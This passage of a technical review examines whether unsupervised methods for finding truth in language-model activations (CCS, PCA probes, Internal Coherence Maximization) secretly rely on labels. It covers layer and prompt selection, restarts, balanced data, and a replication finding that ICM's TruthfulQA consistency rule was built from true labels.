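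But this reply doesn't help a user who has to choose a wording. Farquhar and colleagues know which wording was best only because they had TruthfulQA's answers. A user without answers has three reasonable prompts, whose probes disagree on some questions, and no principled way to choose among them.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the TruthfulQA test on newer and smaller models, but probe accuracy varied so much in every setting that the paper draws no clear conclusion. The effect of wording is therefore less well established than the Chinchilla result alone would suggest. The variance is also a problem for users, because a single trained probe may perform poorly with any of the wordings.

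Using many prompt wordings at once avoids relying on a single one, but it doesn't seem to improve results much. Farquhar and colleagues compared one wording with several and found no major effect. A single wording was slightly worse on one dataset for two of their three models, and slightly better in two other cases.

Canavan and colleagues changed the question, which should matter far more than adding an instruction to be literal. They took statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking website and asked either whether each was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. When they asked about politics, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual accuracy. The same was true when they asked about facts, except with ensembles of PCA probes. Labels could help a researcher choose among wordings of the factual question, but the gains would be limited if the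 probe's answers hardly depend on which question is asked.

Published prompts can also bring in labels from earlier work. The instruction about myths in the Chinchilla experiment came word for word from the original TruthfulQA paper, which had found that it improved the answers models wrote. For their zero-shot baseline, Wen and colleagues used a "highly optimized prompt" that Anthropic had developed for turning pretrained models into assistants. Neither team chose these words by looking at its own test labels. Such help isn't available for a new kind of question, where nobody has yet compared prompts against known answers.

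## Whether settings can be chosen without labels

Users with no labels could still pick good layers, wordings and runs if accuracy correlated with something they could measure without labels. The obvious candidate is the unsupervised loss, which Burns and colleagues used to choose among ten runs of each probe and to set the learning rate.

### What ten restarts can fix

Restarts matter because the loss has many local minima, and different random starts can end at different ones. For example, half of all starts might lead to a probe that detects truth, and the other half to one that detects something else.

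If a single run finds truth half the time and truth probes always have the lower loss, keeping the lowest-loss probe from ten runs finds truth 99.9% of the time. If truth probes and other probes have equal losses, ten runs are no better than one. If truth probes have the higher loss, the user gets one only when all ten runs find truth, which happens 0.1% of the time. Choosing the learning rate by loss has the same weakness, since it helps only if a lower loss means a more truthful probe.

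Choosing among runs could matter more for some datasets than for others. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starts on one layer of Llama-2-7b, using activations from either the answer token or the full stop after it. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their datasets. The last column shows results for one of their own methods, which has no random start.

| Dataset and token | CCS, worst run | CCS, median | CCS, best run | PCA probe | No random start |
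|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| City statements, full stop | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 |
| RTE, full stop | 45 | 57 | 68 | 58 | 58 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 |

On Amazon reviews, choosing among runs makes no difference. On EntailmentBank, a set of scientific explanations, a typical run scores 93% but an unlucky one scores 48%, so restarting and keeping the run with the lowest loss would help a lot if the bad runs also had a higher loss. On RTE, a set of inference questions, someone with labels could pick a run that scores 68%, while someone without them should expect about 57%.

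### Why a low loss need not mean truth

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible CCS loss while reading any yes-or-no property of the questions. The proof is short:

1. Pick any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters.
2. Let the probe give the "Yes" text the probability $h(q_i)$ and the "No" text the probability $1-h(q_i)$.
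3. The consistency loss is $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$.
4. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the confidence loss is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$.
5. The averaged answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + (1-(1-h))] = h$, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

The number of letters in the question is the same in both halves of a pair, but a combination of that property and the answer word flips between them. Any property can be combined with the answer word this way. In the experiment that added Alice's opinion to film reviews, the combination might be whether her word matches the answer word. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results can't distinguish a probe that tracks this match from one that tracks what Alice believes.

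A second theorem covers imperfect probes, since real ones never output exactly 0 or 1. Under the symmetric version of the loss, any trained probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen list of answers and has exactly the same total loss. The new probe keeps the old probabilities for questions where they already give the listed answer, and replaces both probabilities $p$ with $1-p$ for the rest. Reversing a pair this way doesn't change its loss. This is the sign ambiguity again, except that the sign can now differ from question to question.

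The theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may never find them. A linear probe can usually express them on the training questions, at least, because GPT-J's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers each and the 600 training questions supply only 1,200 vectors. Unless those vectors depend on one another in some special way, a linear probe can split the 600 questions in practically any way and still give confident, opposite probabilities to the two vectors in each pair. It can therefore reach a low training loss with almost any set of answers.

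A defender of CCS can reply that countless functions also fit any set of labelled examples and disagree elsewhere, yet supervised probes still work on new questions. A user can also detect a probe that has only memorised an arbitrary split by computing its loss on held-out questions, which needs no labels.

This reply deals with arbitrary splits but not with a real feature such as Alice's opinion, which is just as readable in the held-out questions. In supervised learning, a probe incurs a penalty whenever it follows Alice and she is wrong. CCS has no such penalty, so which feature it finds depends on how prominent each feature is in the activations.

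Farquhar and colleagues show this with a subtler version of the Alice experiment. They gave Chinchilla worked examples in which Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then had to classify a final text that Alice had not yet answered. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave the wrong answer Alice would give on texts about companies while doing well on other topics. The PCA probe stayed accurate on both kinds of text, but a user without labels would have had no reason to prefer it.

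### How closely loss and accuracy are linked

The best evidence for the loss is that it led Burns and colleagues to choose UnifiedQA's encoder, which was 10 points more accurate than the decoder when absurd answers came first. But this evidence covers only one choice on one model.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to accuracy. A probe that ignores its input and gives every text the probability $p$ has a loss of $p^2 + (2p-1)^2$, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at $p = 0.4$. In experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, trained CCS probes with high accuracy sometimes had a higher loss than this on held-out questions.

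A probe can have a high loss and still answer correctly, because its answer depends only on which text gets the higher probability. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No". Its loss on that pair is very high, about 1.53, but its averaged estimate for "Yes" is 0.525, so it answers "Yes", which may well be right. In the same experiments, removing weight decay, a setting that keeps a probe's weights small, made the held-out loss much worse but reduced accuracy only somewhat.

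On easy tasks, the weak link between loss and accuracy may not matter, because many probes are about equally good. When researchers retrained CCS on UnifiedQA without letting it reuse the direction it had just found, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. The loss matters most on datasets like SNLI and RTE, where runs differ a lot. Anyone with 30 trained probes could easily test the link directly on those datasets by ranking the probes by held-out loss and by accuracy, then reporting how well the rankings match.

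Other label-free numbers might do better than the loss. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS on matched safe and harmful statements in 16 models. They averaged the results of ten runs, so their figures are closer to what a user would get from one run than to a best case. For each matched pair, they computed a Contradiction Index,

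$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-),$$

where $x$ is the safe statement, $\bar{x}$ is the harmful one, and the signs mark the answers "Yes" and "No". The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A second metric, Polar Consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other, and is close to zero when the probe treats these alike.

Sadiekh and colleagues designed these metrics to diagnose models, and the metrics would be poor for choosing settings. A probe that gives all four texts a probability of 0.01 has a Contradiction Index of 0.0002 and a Polar Consistency of zero. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the probe distinguishes nothing. A probe that gives everything 0.5 has a Contradiction Index of 0.5. In the larger models, the median index where accuracy reached 75% was 0.41, not far below 0.5. Reversing the probe's sign barely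 changes either metric.

Sadiekh and colleagues also analyzed only models that passed an accuracy threshold of 62.5%, which they needed labels to check. Even among the larger models, only 28% of layers reached 75% accuracy, so a user choosing a layer at random would usually pick one below that level.

### A warning sign in the spread of directions

The method without a random start in the table above finds the unit vector $w$ that maximises

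$$-\sum_i \left(w^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^+)\right)\left(w^\top \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right).$$

A pair adds a lot to this sum when its two halves are far from zero on opposite sides. Standard linear algebra finds the best direction exactly, then the second best and so on, and gives each a score called an eigenvalue. Schouten and Bloem find that this method matches CCS where CCS is reliable and scores between CCS's best and worst runs where it isn't. On SNLI it gets 82%, a little below the CCS median, but avoids the risk of a CCS run that gets 49%.

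The eigenvalues also provide a warning, without labels, that CCS may vary between runs. They were consistently more even on the datasets where it did. On Amazon reviews the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ in one clear way, while on SNLI the eigenvalues are much more even.

Such a warning appeared on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. Two eigenvalues stood out, so Schouten and Bloem read the examples that scored highest and lowest on the first direction. That direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. In one question, a man cut in line, and the choices for what happened next were "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

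This criterion has the most direct evidence for truth probes of any here, though that evidence comes from one layer of one model. It does not warn the user when the pairs differ mainly in whether they match Alice's opinion, because the first eigenvalue will stand out in that case too. Reading the extreme examples might reveal the problem if the user thinks to look for it.

### Choosing the probe with the most varied predictions

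Another label-free criterion comes from research on whether a model's own answers are correct. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) consider a developer who has only easy questions, which the model nearly always gets right. A probe trained on these has too few examples of errors to learn to recognize uncertainty. They therefore train the probe on a slightly damaged version of the model and then apply it to the original. The damage can come from dropout, for example, which adds random noise.

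The developer has to decide how much damage to do without any hard questions to test on. Hager and colleagues choose the setting whose probe gives the most varied predictions on easy questions:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \operatorname{Var}\left[\hat{p}^{(h)}\right].$$

Here $h$ is a setting, such as the amount of dropout, and $\hat{p}^{(h)}$ are the resulting probe's predictions. A probe that is always confident has almost no variance, so a larger variance suggests that the probe has learned to distinguish degrees of confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes whose predictions varied more on 500 easy science questions had clearly better Brier scores on hard ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

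Dropout set this way improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUROC fell in six of them. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, one Llama probe's Brier score improved from 0.494 to 0.227 while its AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624. The probe became less overconfident but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which a truth probe has to do.

The criterion is unlikely to carry over to CCS. Hager and colleagues trained their probes on labels, so every candidate was already trained to predict the right thing. CCS candidates may track different things, and a probe that follows Alice's opinion has predictions just as varied as one that follows truth. The variance can't exceed 0.25, which any probe reaches by assigning 1 to half the questions and 0 to the rest, regardless of which half gets which. The confidence loss in CCS already pushes predictions toward 0 and 1.

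### Choosing among programs that learn from unlabelled data

*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free selection on a larger scale, using images. Language-model agents wrote programs that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The study used six datasets, each with two amounts of labelled data. For each pool of programs, it compared the test accuracy of the program a user would have chosen with that of the best program, which was identified using test labels.

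Choosing by a label-free metric lost about 11 points on average across the 12 settings, ranging from 2 points on photographs of scenes to 24 on eye scans. Choosing with a small labelled validation set did no better, losing about 12 points on average and 47 at worst, although the agents in that comparison had produced a different pool of programs.

Lin and colleagues explain that several label-free metrics fail because they measure qualities of the features a program computes from an image. Many programs use the same fixed features and differ only in what they do with them, so these metrics give them all the same score. The problem would be worse for truth probes, because all CCS runs at one layer read the same activations. A metric computed from activations could help choose a layer, but not between runs at that layer.

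They also warn that generating more programs can widen the gap between the best program and the one a user picks without labels. The same can happen when a user adds more layers, wordings and restarts to a search for a probe, because the extra candidates can only improve the best available probe but may not improve the one the user picks.

### Agreement among candidates

A user can also use the candidates' combined predictions in place of labels. Kay and colleagues add up the predictions of all the candidate models to get a consensus answer for each example, then score each model against those answers. Without any labels, this method matched or beat the best earlier label-free methods on 20 of their 26 selection tasks.

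A consensus among candidate probes is a good substitute for labels when the probes make different mistakes. If 11 probes are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. If all 11 make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, but every probe gets a perfect score against it.

Truth probes are closer to the second case. They read the same model, often with the same loss, and Farquhar and colleagues found that even CCS and the PCA probe agree more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. If six of ten probes track Alice's opinion and four track the truth, the consensus is Alice's opinion, and the four that track the truth get the lowest scores. The user would also have to align the probes' signs first, because probes with opposite signs cancel out.

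Disagreement between runs is more informative. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, the CCS runs agree on most topics and split on companies. A user who saw this pattern would know that the runs had found two different features and which texts to look at, but not which group of runs was right.

### Buying a few well-chosen labels

Labels are most useful where candidates disagree. When two probes disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. Suppose probes on two layers differ by 15 points in accuracy and disagree on a quarter of the questions. The more accurate probe is then right on 80% of those disagreements. Labelling seven of them and choosing the probe that is right more often identifies the better layer 97% of the time. A user who labelled questions at random would need about 28 to collect seven disagreements.

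The number of labels needed rises quickly as the candidate layers get closer in accuracy. If two layers differ by only five points and still disagree on a quarter of the questions, the better one is right on just 60% of the disagreements. Picking it 95% of the time takes about 65 labelled disagreements, which means labelling about 260 questions if they are drawn at random.

Kay and colleagues automate this for larger pools, which had between 9 and 240 candidates in their tests. Their method, CODA, starts from the consensus and keeps a running probability that each model is the best. At each step it asks a person to label the example expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. This gets it near the best model with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, while earlier methods often needed several hundred or more.

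CODA was the best method on four of the benchmark's eight yes-or-no tasks, but did worse than random labelling on three. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its accumulated error over 100 labels was six times that of random labelling. One answer was much more common than the other, but CODA assumed a more even mix and ended up choosing a model that always gave the same answer. Someone applying CODA to truth probes would face the same risk, because without labels they wouldn't know what share of the statements is true.

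Lin and colleagues tested whether labels are better used for choosing a program than for training. With a fixed number of labels, they either trained on all of them and chose a program without labels, or trained on half and used the rest to choose. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from switching to the second method.

| How the selection labels were chosen | Textures | Scenes | Aerial photos | Eye scans | Counting objects | Driving |
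|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −4.7 | −0.8 | −3.5 | +26.1 | −5.8 | +10.0 |
| By CODA | −2.5 | −2.1 | −0.9 | +21.2 | −29.1 | +14.6 |

Using labels for selection helped a lot on eye scans and driving, where label-free selection had done badly, but lowered accuracy elsewhere. Random labels gained 3.6 points on average and CODA gained only 0.2, mostly because it failed at counting objects. CCS trains without labels, so using labels for selection wouldn't reduce its training data. The alternative is to train a supervised probe on the same labels.

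Picking a good probe also takes far fewer labels than showing that it is good. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, recommend testing each setting against a tolerated error rate and keeping only those that pass. Suppose a user is choosing among 32 layers, wants an error rate below 30%, and accepts a 5% chance of approving even one layer that fails this standard. By Hoeffding's inequality, a layer with a measured error rate of 20% passes only if the user has at least 324 labels. The labelled examples must be chosen at random, because a sample of disagreements would misstate the error rate.

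None of these studies tested active selection on truth probes, but the company experiment shows how well it could work. If each group of runs is consistent, a single label on a text about a company would show which group follows Alice. Anyone can supply that label by reading the text. A few labels can therefore let a user reject a bad run, provided the runs disagree on a question that a person can answer.

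## Whether the data and the consistency rules already contain the answers

The person who builds a dataset may use the answers to choose the questions, or to write rules about which answers are consistent with each other. Labels can then affect the result even if no one uses them in later steps, such as training a probe or picking a layer.

### What an even split is worth

Burns and colleagues equalised the two answers before dividing each dataset into training and test questions, and their calibrated baseline depends on this. With $l_+$ and $l_-$ for the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", calibrated prompting answers "Yes" when

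$$l_+ > l_- + \gamma,$$

with $\gamma$ set so that half of the answers come out as "Yes". This raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Among the five models in those averages, which leave out T0, DeBERTa gained the most, 7.7 points, and GPT-J the least, 2.8.

Setting $\gamma$ requires no labels for individual questions, but it does require knowing that half the correct answers are "Yes". If the true share were 90%, a method that answers "Yes" half the time would get 40% of the questions wrong even if it ranked them perfectly.

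CCS makes nearly the same assumption, though it is harder to see. A CCS probe answers "Yes" when $p(x^+)$ is larger than $p(x^-)$. The offset $b$ cancels from this comparison, so the answer depends only on whether

$$\theta^\top\left(\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right)$$

is above or below zero. Because CCS subtracts each group's mean, these scores average zero over the dataset, whatever the direction. The probe therefore divides the questions around their own average, and it tends to give both answers about equally often.

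Suppose a probe gets 90% of questions right on a balanced dataset, and its scores for each answer follow bell curves of equal width. If 90% of the questions instead have the answer "Yes", subtracting the means moves the "Yes" questions towards the dividing line. With its direction unchanged, the probe then gets 60% of the "Yes" questions and 99% of the "No" questions right. Its overall accuracy is 64%, while answering "Yes" every time would get 90%.

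A user who knew the true share of "Yes" answers could fix this by moving the dividing line until 90% of the answers were "Yes", which would bring accuracy to about 95%. A hundred randomly chosen labels would estimate that share with a standard error of three percentage points.

Moving the line doesn't help if the probe finds the wrong direction, and an uneven mix makes that more likely. If $q$ is the share of questions with the answer "Yes", the variance that truth contributes to the differences within pairs is proportional to

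$$4q(1-q).$$

When a share $q$ of the answers are "Yes", the variance due to truth is $4q(1-q)$ times what it is in balanced data. This is 1 for an even split, 0.84 when $q$ is 70%, 0.36 at 90% and 0.04 at 99%. Suppose some other feature, such as whether Alice's opinion matches the answer word, has half as much variance as truth does in balanced data. A PCA probe would find truth until $q$ passed about 85%, and would then find the feature for Alice's opinion instead.

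Experiments on IMDB film reviews suggest that both problems occur in practice. CCS's accuracy and AUROC both fell as the mix of answers became more uneven. AUROC doesn't depend on where the dividing line is, so the direction must have got worse too. The drop was smaller on RTE. CCS held up well on some datasets, as expected where truth is by far the most prominent difference between the halves of a pair.

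This doesn't make the comparison between CCS and calibrated prompting unfair, since both benefit from the even split. But a user with uneven data can prompt the model without calibration, while CCS still needs the means subtracted.

### When balance is free

Researchers can sometimes get an even split of true and false statements without labels. If a question has two options and exactly one is right, shuffling their order makes the first option correct about half the time. In a comparison task, including both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" for every pair makes exactly half of the statements true.

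Building the pairs may still require labels, though. For one task, Wen and colleagues paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman and asked which the man had written. They could build these pairs only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

Many of the questions people most want answered don't come in pairs. For example, a company checking its AI agents for law-breaking has records, most of which presumably show no law-breaking, but no pairs to shuffle. Canavan and colleagues have since tested label-free methods on unbalanced data, and none did reliably well.

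### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

An even split gives a method information about the dataset as a whole. A consistency rule can give it much more, because the rule links the answer to one question with the answer to another. ICM uses such rules heavily.

ICM starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled examples. An example might be a mathematics problem with a proposed solution, followed by the words "I think this Claim is". ICM searches for a "True" or "False" label for every example. Researchers then finetune the model on these labels or put the labelled examples in its prompt.

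The search needs a way to score a set of labels without knowing the right ones. Wen and colleagues hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples, and compute the probability it gives to the hidden label. Adding up the logarithms over all examples gives the mutual predictability,

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right),$$

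where $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ an example and $y_i$ its label. It is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up, such as mathematical correctness.

Labelling everything "True" is also very predictable. To block this, the full score subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

Two labels contradict each other if they break a rule that the researchers supply. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

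Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example, strongly favouring those that a consistency rule links to examples already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable, given the other labelled examples.
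4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations for the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises by some amount $\Delta$. If the score falls, so that $\Delta$ is negative, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the search becomes pickier. At step $n$ it is

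$$T = \max\left(0.01,\ \frac{10}{1 + 0.99\log n}\right).$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. Adding a label with a probability of 0.9 that doesn't affect the other labels' probabilities changes the score by $50 \times \ln 0.9 \approx -5.3$. The search keeps such a label 59% of the time at the first step but only 5% of the time at the hundredth. If the label's probability is only 0.6, the search keeps it 8% of the time even at the first step. So the search mostly keeps labels to which the model assigns a probability near 1, or labels that make others easier to predict.

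By contrast, the penalty for contradictions is small. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, while raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 2.7. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and why they added the repair in step 4. The rules therefore affect the labels mainly through the repair, which applies them directly.

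ICM largely avoids the sign problem because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which already mean something to the model. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with entirely wrong labels, accuracy dropped only moderately. A rule that two different answers can't both be true also helps to fix the sign, because it allows one true answer and two false ones but not two true answers and one false one.

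### How close ICM comes to true labels

The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.1 models that learned from different kinds of label. Wen and colleagues used the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other tasks. They produced the GPT-4o labels by asking GPT-4o about each example ten times and taking the majority answer.

| Task | ICM labels | Dataset labels | GPT-4o labels |
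|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, is this solution correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA, is this answer correct? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Blog posts, which did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca, which reply is better? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

Each Alpaca dataset label comes from one human annotator, while the test labels are majority votes over four, so ICM could score higher than training on the dataset labels. On the other three tasks, ICM scores within about a point of training on true labels. The TruthfulQA test has 1,000 answers, so the standard error is about 0.9 points and chance could account for the difference there.

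Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a commercial scale, using a variant that replaces long prompts with finetuning. They had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. However, the reward model did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

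### Checks against leaked labels

Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed "too good to be true", and they checked in three ways that they hadn't accidentally trained on the labels. They reran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the search on that file. Finally, one co-author used a different codebase to reproduce the findings on another model, the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model.

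Wen and colleagues also took care in setting $\alpha$. When a weight of 50 made the search reject too many labels, they lowered it to 30 or 20, and they say they judged this by the speed of the search, without any validation data. In the example above, a weight of 20 raises the chance of keeping the 0.9 label at step 100 from 5% to 31%, so the speed does depend strongly on $\alpha$. It is less clear whether they also avoided validation data when choosing to start with about eight labels, because they report that starting with none gives near-random performance, and measuring performance requires correct labels.

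Their comparison with CCS doesn't flatter ICM either, since they gave CCS its best layer and its better sign.

Another experiment works as a control, although it was run for a different reason. It used pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without being given this preference, ICM did no better than chance at identifying the better poem. If the code had been leaking labels in comparison tasks generally, ICM should have solved this one too. The experiment can't rule out a leak specific to one dataset.

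### A rule built from the answers

Wen and colleagues state the consistency rule for GSM8K and TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, uses nearly the same wording. For GSM8K, anyone can apply this rule without labels by comparing the final numbers. If one solution gives 5 and another gives 8, at most one is correct.

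TruthfulQA is harder, because a question can have several correct answers in different words. Someone has to decide which answers count as different.

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a replication of ICM using its official code. They report that the original TruthfulQA experiments based the consistency rule on the true labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same predicted label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this rule in their own tests so that the results would be comparable, but warned that it can leak the answers.

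Take the question "Why do veins look blue?", with three proposed answers and invented probabilities for how true the model finds each one.

| Proposed answer | Truth | Model's probability | Judged alone | Stated rule | Groups from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because of how light scatters in skin | True | 0.97 | True | True | True |
| The blood in them is dark red and only looks blue | True | 0.40 | False | False | True |
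| Because blood without oxygen is blue | False | 0.55 | True | False | False |
| Number correct | | | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The model is confident only about the first answer. Under the stated rule, it rejects the third answer correctly but also rejects the second, which is true. With the groups built from true labels, the first two answers must both be true or both be false, and the third must be the opposite. Multiplying the probabilities makes the correct one of these two possibilities about 18 times as likely, so the model's confidence about the first answer is enough to settle the other two.

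An obviously false answer can do the same. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, with four wrong answers: London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. Under the stated rule, knowing that London is wrong doesn't help a model judge Saint Petersburg. Under the scheme used in the experiments, the four answers must be all true or all false, so a model that knows London hosts the British government can reject Saint Petersburg too. Even a model that knows nothing about London might avoid labelling all four answers true, because only one city can be the biggest.

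This is a lot of supervision. ICM's training set for TruthfulQA had 2,560 examples. If each question had five proposed answers, that would be 512 questions, and the groups would leave only one yes-or-no choice per question. The true labels would then have supplied up to 2,048 of the 2,560 bits needed to label the examples. By comparison, choosing one layer out of 32 conveys five bits.

Grouping can also raise accuracy even if the model understands no more than before. If a model judges each of five answers with 70% accuracy and independent errors, a majority vote over the group gets 84% of the labels right. Giving more weight to the confident judgements would raise accuracy further.

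It is hard to know how much of the 90.9% on TruthfulQA depends on this. The comparison with GPT-4o gives a reason for suspicion. ICM's labels beat GPT-4o's by 2 to 3 points on the other three tasks but by 9 on TruthfulQA, the task where the rule used true labels. GPT-4o judged every answer by itself, without the groups. (GPT-4o may also just be worse at spotting the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about.)

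However, Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule and found that TruthfulQA results got only moderately worse. The leak also affects only the training labels, since the trained model judges each test answer alone. So the leak probably explains only part of the result. A researcher could measure that part by grouping the answers by meaning, without looking at the labels, and running the search again.

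Wen and colleagues ran a check with the labels removed from the data file, but it wouldn't necessarily have caught this. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that each example carries an identifier showing which combinations of labels are possible. If the new file kept those identifiers, it still contained the information from the labels.

The other tasks don't have this problem. On GSM8K, the rule needs only the final numbers, and it can be slightly wrong because the true labels also depend on whether the intermediate steps are correct. On Alpaca and the blog posts, the rule follows from the meaning of "better" and from how the researchers built the pairs.

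### When to stop the search

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on Alpaca and the blog posts, in batches of 256 examples. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the batch was complete. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. They confirmed with ICM's developers that they had used the same settings as the original experiments, and other researchers they spoke to had similar trouble.

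A user with true labels could stop the Alpaca search at its peak, but one without them would run it to the end and get labels slightly less accurate than coin flips. The choice of stopping point can therefore change accuracy by up to 29 points in this run, more than any choice of layer, sign or wording discussed so far, except reversing the sign of a good probe. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report the peak accuracy because users couldn't assume they had a validation set good enough to find the peak.

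The fall in accuracy is too large to be explained by hard examples at the end of the batch. If accuracy had peaked after 100 labels and the model had then guessed at random on the other 156, accuracy would have ended at around 60%. It ended at 46%, so the search must have overturned many correct labels or mislabeled most of the later examples.

A user might be able to spot the collapse by tracking the average per label of the score that the search maximises. The total is unsuitable because every label adds the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so larger sets tend to have lower totals. If the average fell along with the accuracy, a user could go back to the labels from before the fall. If it kept rising, the search would be working as designed, and more searching would not help.

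One could also run the search from several random starts and see whether the labels agree, but this takes a lot of computation. Predicting each hidden label takes a separate pass through the model, so checking one new label takes as many passes as there are labels already. A batch of 256 takes roughly 33,000 passes if each example needs one attempt, but Wen and colleagues report an average of 2.0 to 3.9 attempts. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours for one such batch with the 70B model on four high-end graphics processors.

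These failures show that the published settings don't reliably give the published accuracy, and a user without labels couldn't measure accuracy to tell a good run from a bad one. They don't show that the original results were wrong. Wen and colleagues report averages over three runs for their main tasks, and a co-author reproduced the findings independently.

### How far simpler methods get

If ICM's results came from its elaborate search, simpler methods should do much worse. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by building methods from individual parts of ICM. None of these methods directly maximises mutual predictability.

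| Method | Procedure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot | Put examples with random labels in the prompt, half "True" and half "False" | The model recognises the task once it sees the format |
| Bootstrap | Use the model's own answers as examples in the next round, half "True" and half "False" | The first answers are better than chance |
| Confident bootstrap | Do the same with only the most confident answers | Confidence goes with accuracy |
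| Consistent zero-shot | Compare the model's answers to each question and remove contradictions | Questions come with several answers and a correct rule linking them |
| Consistent bootstrap | Remove contradictions after every round | Everything that the bootstrap and consistent zero-shot assume |

Each method was measured by how much of the gap it closed between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a point of its score with true labels. On GSM8K, four random labels gave about 61%, roughly 10 points above zero-shot, while 16 true labels gave about 68%.

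Examples with random labels show the model what kind of answer the researcher wants, so it can use what it has already learned. The labels contain no information about which answers are right, so this part of the improvement comes from neither hidden supervision nor a search that discovers the truth.

The consistent bootstrap closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues instead finetuned models on labels from this method, updating the labels as the model improved, they closed 91% to 99% of the gap to finetuning on true labels. On TruthfulQA, though, the method relies on the leaked groups. Finetuning on consistent zero-shot answers was almost enough by itself for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA, even with the leak.

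The TruthfulQA results are easier to interpret with the plain bootstrap, which uses no groups. Each round brought the model closer to its accuracy with true labels in the prompt. On GSM8K, the model needed at least two rounds to improve much. Shrivastava and colleagues chose two rounds and found that more rounds or more examples added at most 1 or 2 points. They needed true labels to learn this, but the choice matters so little that a user could copy it fairly safely.

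The methods rely on balanced data. The bootstrap fills each prompt with equal numbers of "True" and "False" answers, and the confident version keeps the 64 most confident answers of each kind from a set of 512. If only 5% of the answers were true, the set would contain about 26 true ones, so at least 38 of the 64 examples marked "True" would be wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues describe their conditions as idealised partly for this reason.

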